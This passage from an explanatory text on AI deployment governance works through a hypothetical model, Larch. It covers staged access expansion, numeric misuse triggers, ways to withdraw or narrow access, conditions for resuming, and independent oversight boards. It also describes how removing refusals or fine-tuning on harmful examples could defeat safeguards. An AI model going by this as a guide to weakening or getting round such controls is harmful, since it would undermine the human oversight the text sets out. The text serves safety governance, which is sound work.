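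The combined risk may be even higher, because the 0.4 failure rate applies when staff inspect the training examples, which they can do for 50 sets a week but not 5,000. If seven in ten harmful requests get through without inspection, the expected number of harmful uses rises to 35.

The estimate of 5 harmful uses from growth alone is also uncertain, because finding no attempts on 1,000 accounts rules out only shares above about 1 in 333, at 95% confidence. At that share, growth alone would lead to 30 harmful uses. The company therefore approves a smaller expansion and records the decision as follows.

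| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision, March 1 | Up to 500 organisations and 10,000 accounts; fine-tuning only for the original 50 organisations |
| Assessed conditions | Vetted users; hosted API; refusals and filter as tested; no internet access; staff inspect all fine-tuning examples |
| Evidence | No known misuse in six months; safeguard tests with and without fine-tuning; 0.65 expected harmful uses, or 3.9 if the share is 1 in 333 |
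| Person responsible | Head of safety, or a named deputy in her absence |
| If a review misses its deadline | The 450 new organisations move to the public version until the review ends |
| Expiry | August 31, with a full review from July 1; without a new decision, all users move to the public version |

The approval also has six triggers.

| Signal | Level | Review deadline | Access during the review |
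|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed attempts at misuse | Eight since March 1 | 10 working days | Existing users continue; no new accounts |
| Weekly test of Larch with 1,000 harmful requests | More than 130 get through | 5 working days | Existing users continue with the public filter |
| The same test on a fine-tuned version | More than 450 get through | 5 working days | Fine-tuned versions go offline; ordinary Larch stays available |
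| Monthly check of 200 accounts | Unvetted people are using at least three | 10 working days | Those accounts close; no new accounts |
| New tool or connection, direct or indirect | Any | Before launch | Existing access continues without it |
| Expected harmful uses, recalculated for every proposed change | More than 2 | Before the change | Existing access continues unchanged |

The last trigger catches small changes that add up, because each calculation includes everything that has changed since March 1.

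Setting the trigger at eight attempts is a compromise between false alarms and missed warnings. If the assessors' guess is right, 10,000 accounts should produce five attempts on average, with about a 13% chance of reaching eight and causing a false alarm. If harmful users are twice as common, the trigger has a 78% chance of being reached. Lowering it to six would raise that chance to 93%, but would also raise the chance of a false alarm to 38%. These figures assume that all the accounts open on March 1 and that staff notice every attempt.

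The company also decides in advance what would justify admitting all 5,000 organisations while restricting fine-tuning to the original 50. There must be no more than four confirmed attempts by August 31. With four attempts, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of harmful users is about 9 in 10,000. The full expansion would then lead to about 9.4 harmful uses, just within the company's limit. With five attempts, the figure would be 10.8.

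Even if the original guess is right, the company has only about a 44% chance of seeing four attempts or fewer, so the stage can change the decision. If it sees five or more, the company can still improve the filter and recalculate.

### Withdrawing access

The triggers are useful only if the company can reduce access when a review finds a problem. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of response, which a company can combine.

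| Response | Example for Larch |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Suspend one organisation, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Restrict abilities or features | Switch off fine-tuning, or filter more answers |
| Restrict uses | Prohibit high-stakes uses, or disconnect tools |
| Shut down | Withdraw Larch, possibly along with earlier versions |

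In one hypothetical case, a company raises its limit on requests, which makes autonomous agents much more useful, and some users start running harmful campaigns with them. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers on an approved list. This removes the permission that enabled the campaigns without shutting the model down.

A company can respond narrowly to a trigger only if it has prepared to do so. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone because it had no way to exclude only foreign nationals. The company behind Larch can switch off fine-tuning without cutting off ordinary access only if its engineers have separated the two. They must also be able to disable the fine-tuned versions that customers have already made, since blocking new ones would leave those running.

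A rollback to an older model may not help either, because the older model could have the same fault. The rollback could also break a customer's software, for example if the older model can't handle prompts as long as the customer's.

Customers depend on a model more as they build it into their work. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, both before customers had come to depend on them. A security team that has used Larch every night for a year may have no other way to do the same checks.

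O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend that developers and customers agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, conventional software or human staff. Contracts should also let the developer suspend access in an emergency, so that it isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model because it promised constant service. The company could test Larch's fallback by moving each customer to the public version for an afternoon and asking what stopped working.

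The conditions for restoring access need to be as definite as the triggers. The author of an Alignment Forum post, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, searched the literature with Claude and reports finding hardly any concrete standards for resuming after a pause. The post cites a proposal by Alaga and Schuett to set a stricter standard for resuming than for pausing. Larch's second trigger goes off when more than 130 test requests get through, so the company might restore the looser filter only after a test in which no more than 110 do. The gap makes access less likely to switch on and off because of small random changes in test results.

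None of the five responses works on copies of published weights. O'Brien, Ee and Williams exclude open models from their framework for this reason, and advise developers to make separate arrangements with partners who hold the weights. If the company published Larch's weights, it could still write triggers, but they would lead mainly to public warnings, help for defenders or a decision not to publish the next model. The company would therefore have to do the whole assessment before release. It should assume that some users will remove the refusals, fine-tune Larch on harmful examples and connect it to the internet, and publish the weights only if the risk would still be acceptable after all of these changes.

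### Objections to written triggers

Staff who receive too many alarms start to ignore them. O'Brien, Ee and Williams call this alert fatigue and suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering more answers, and a high one for shutdown. The company can also estimate beforehand how many false alarms a trigger will cause. If the true failure rate of Larch's safeguards stays at 10%, a trigger level of 130 in the weekly test has less than a 3% chance of causing any false alarm in six months, while a level of 110 would cause one about every seven weeks.

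A more basic objection is that people may fill in records without thinking. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found little good evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although engineers have used them for decades. Writing one takes money that could pay for other safety work. They also consider credible the criticism that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may overlook contrary evidence. But they add that the benefit of almost any safety activity is hard to measure, so poor evidence doesn't show that safety cases are useless.

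A short record that affects access is easier to defend than a long report that nobody uses. Larch's record led the company to admit 500 organisations instead of 5,000. The company should probably delete any entry that couldn't change who gets access, what they can do or when it next reviews the decision. It could also ask someone outside the project to write the best case against the approval, which would partly counter the bias towards a favourable conclusion.

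**Suspending access can harm defenders.** A hospital's security team might lose Larch during an attack, while the attackers keep using another model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams warn that in some industries a shutdown could even cause deaths. Most of Larch's triggers therefore stop access from expanding or remove one feature, and existing users can keep using the model. The company could also keep a list of organisations that would retain access in an emergency.

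Such a list isn't always safe. In another invented case from O'Brien, Ee and Williams, a company considers keeping access for its approved customers but withdraws the model from everyone because it decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts. The company behind Larch should do the same if it can't tell which accounts are secure, but a doubt about one organisation doesn't justify cutting off the other 499.

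The head of safety may also report to an executive who wants the launch. A written deadline lets anyone with access to the record see that a review is late, but it doesn't stop her from reaching the conclusion her boss wants. O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe how COVID-19 vaccine trials dealt with a similar conflict. When a participant became ill, the investigator had to tell the company sponsoring the trial, which had to inform the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and made a recommendation, which regulators reviewed.

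The company could follow this model by letting either the head of safety or an outside board suspend access to Larch, and requiring both to agree before restoring it. The board would need to see the test results and logs, and its members should have fixed terms so that the company can't dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. Needing both approvals would slow restarts. O'Brien, Ee and Williams note that AstraZeneca had to satisfy regulators in five countries before resuming one of its trials. When a suspension affects defenders, the board should have a deadline too.
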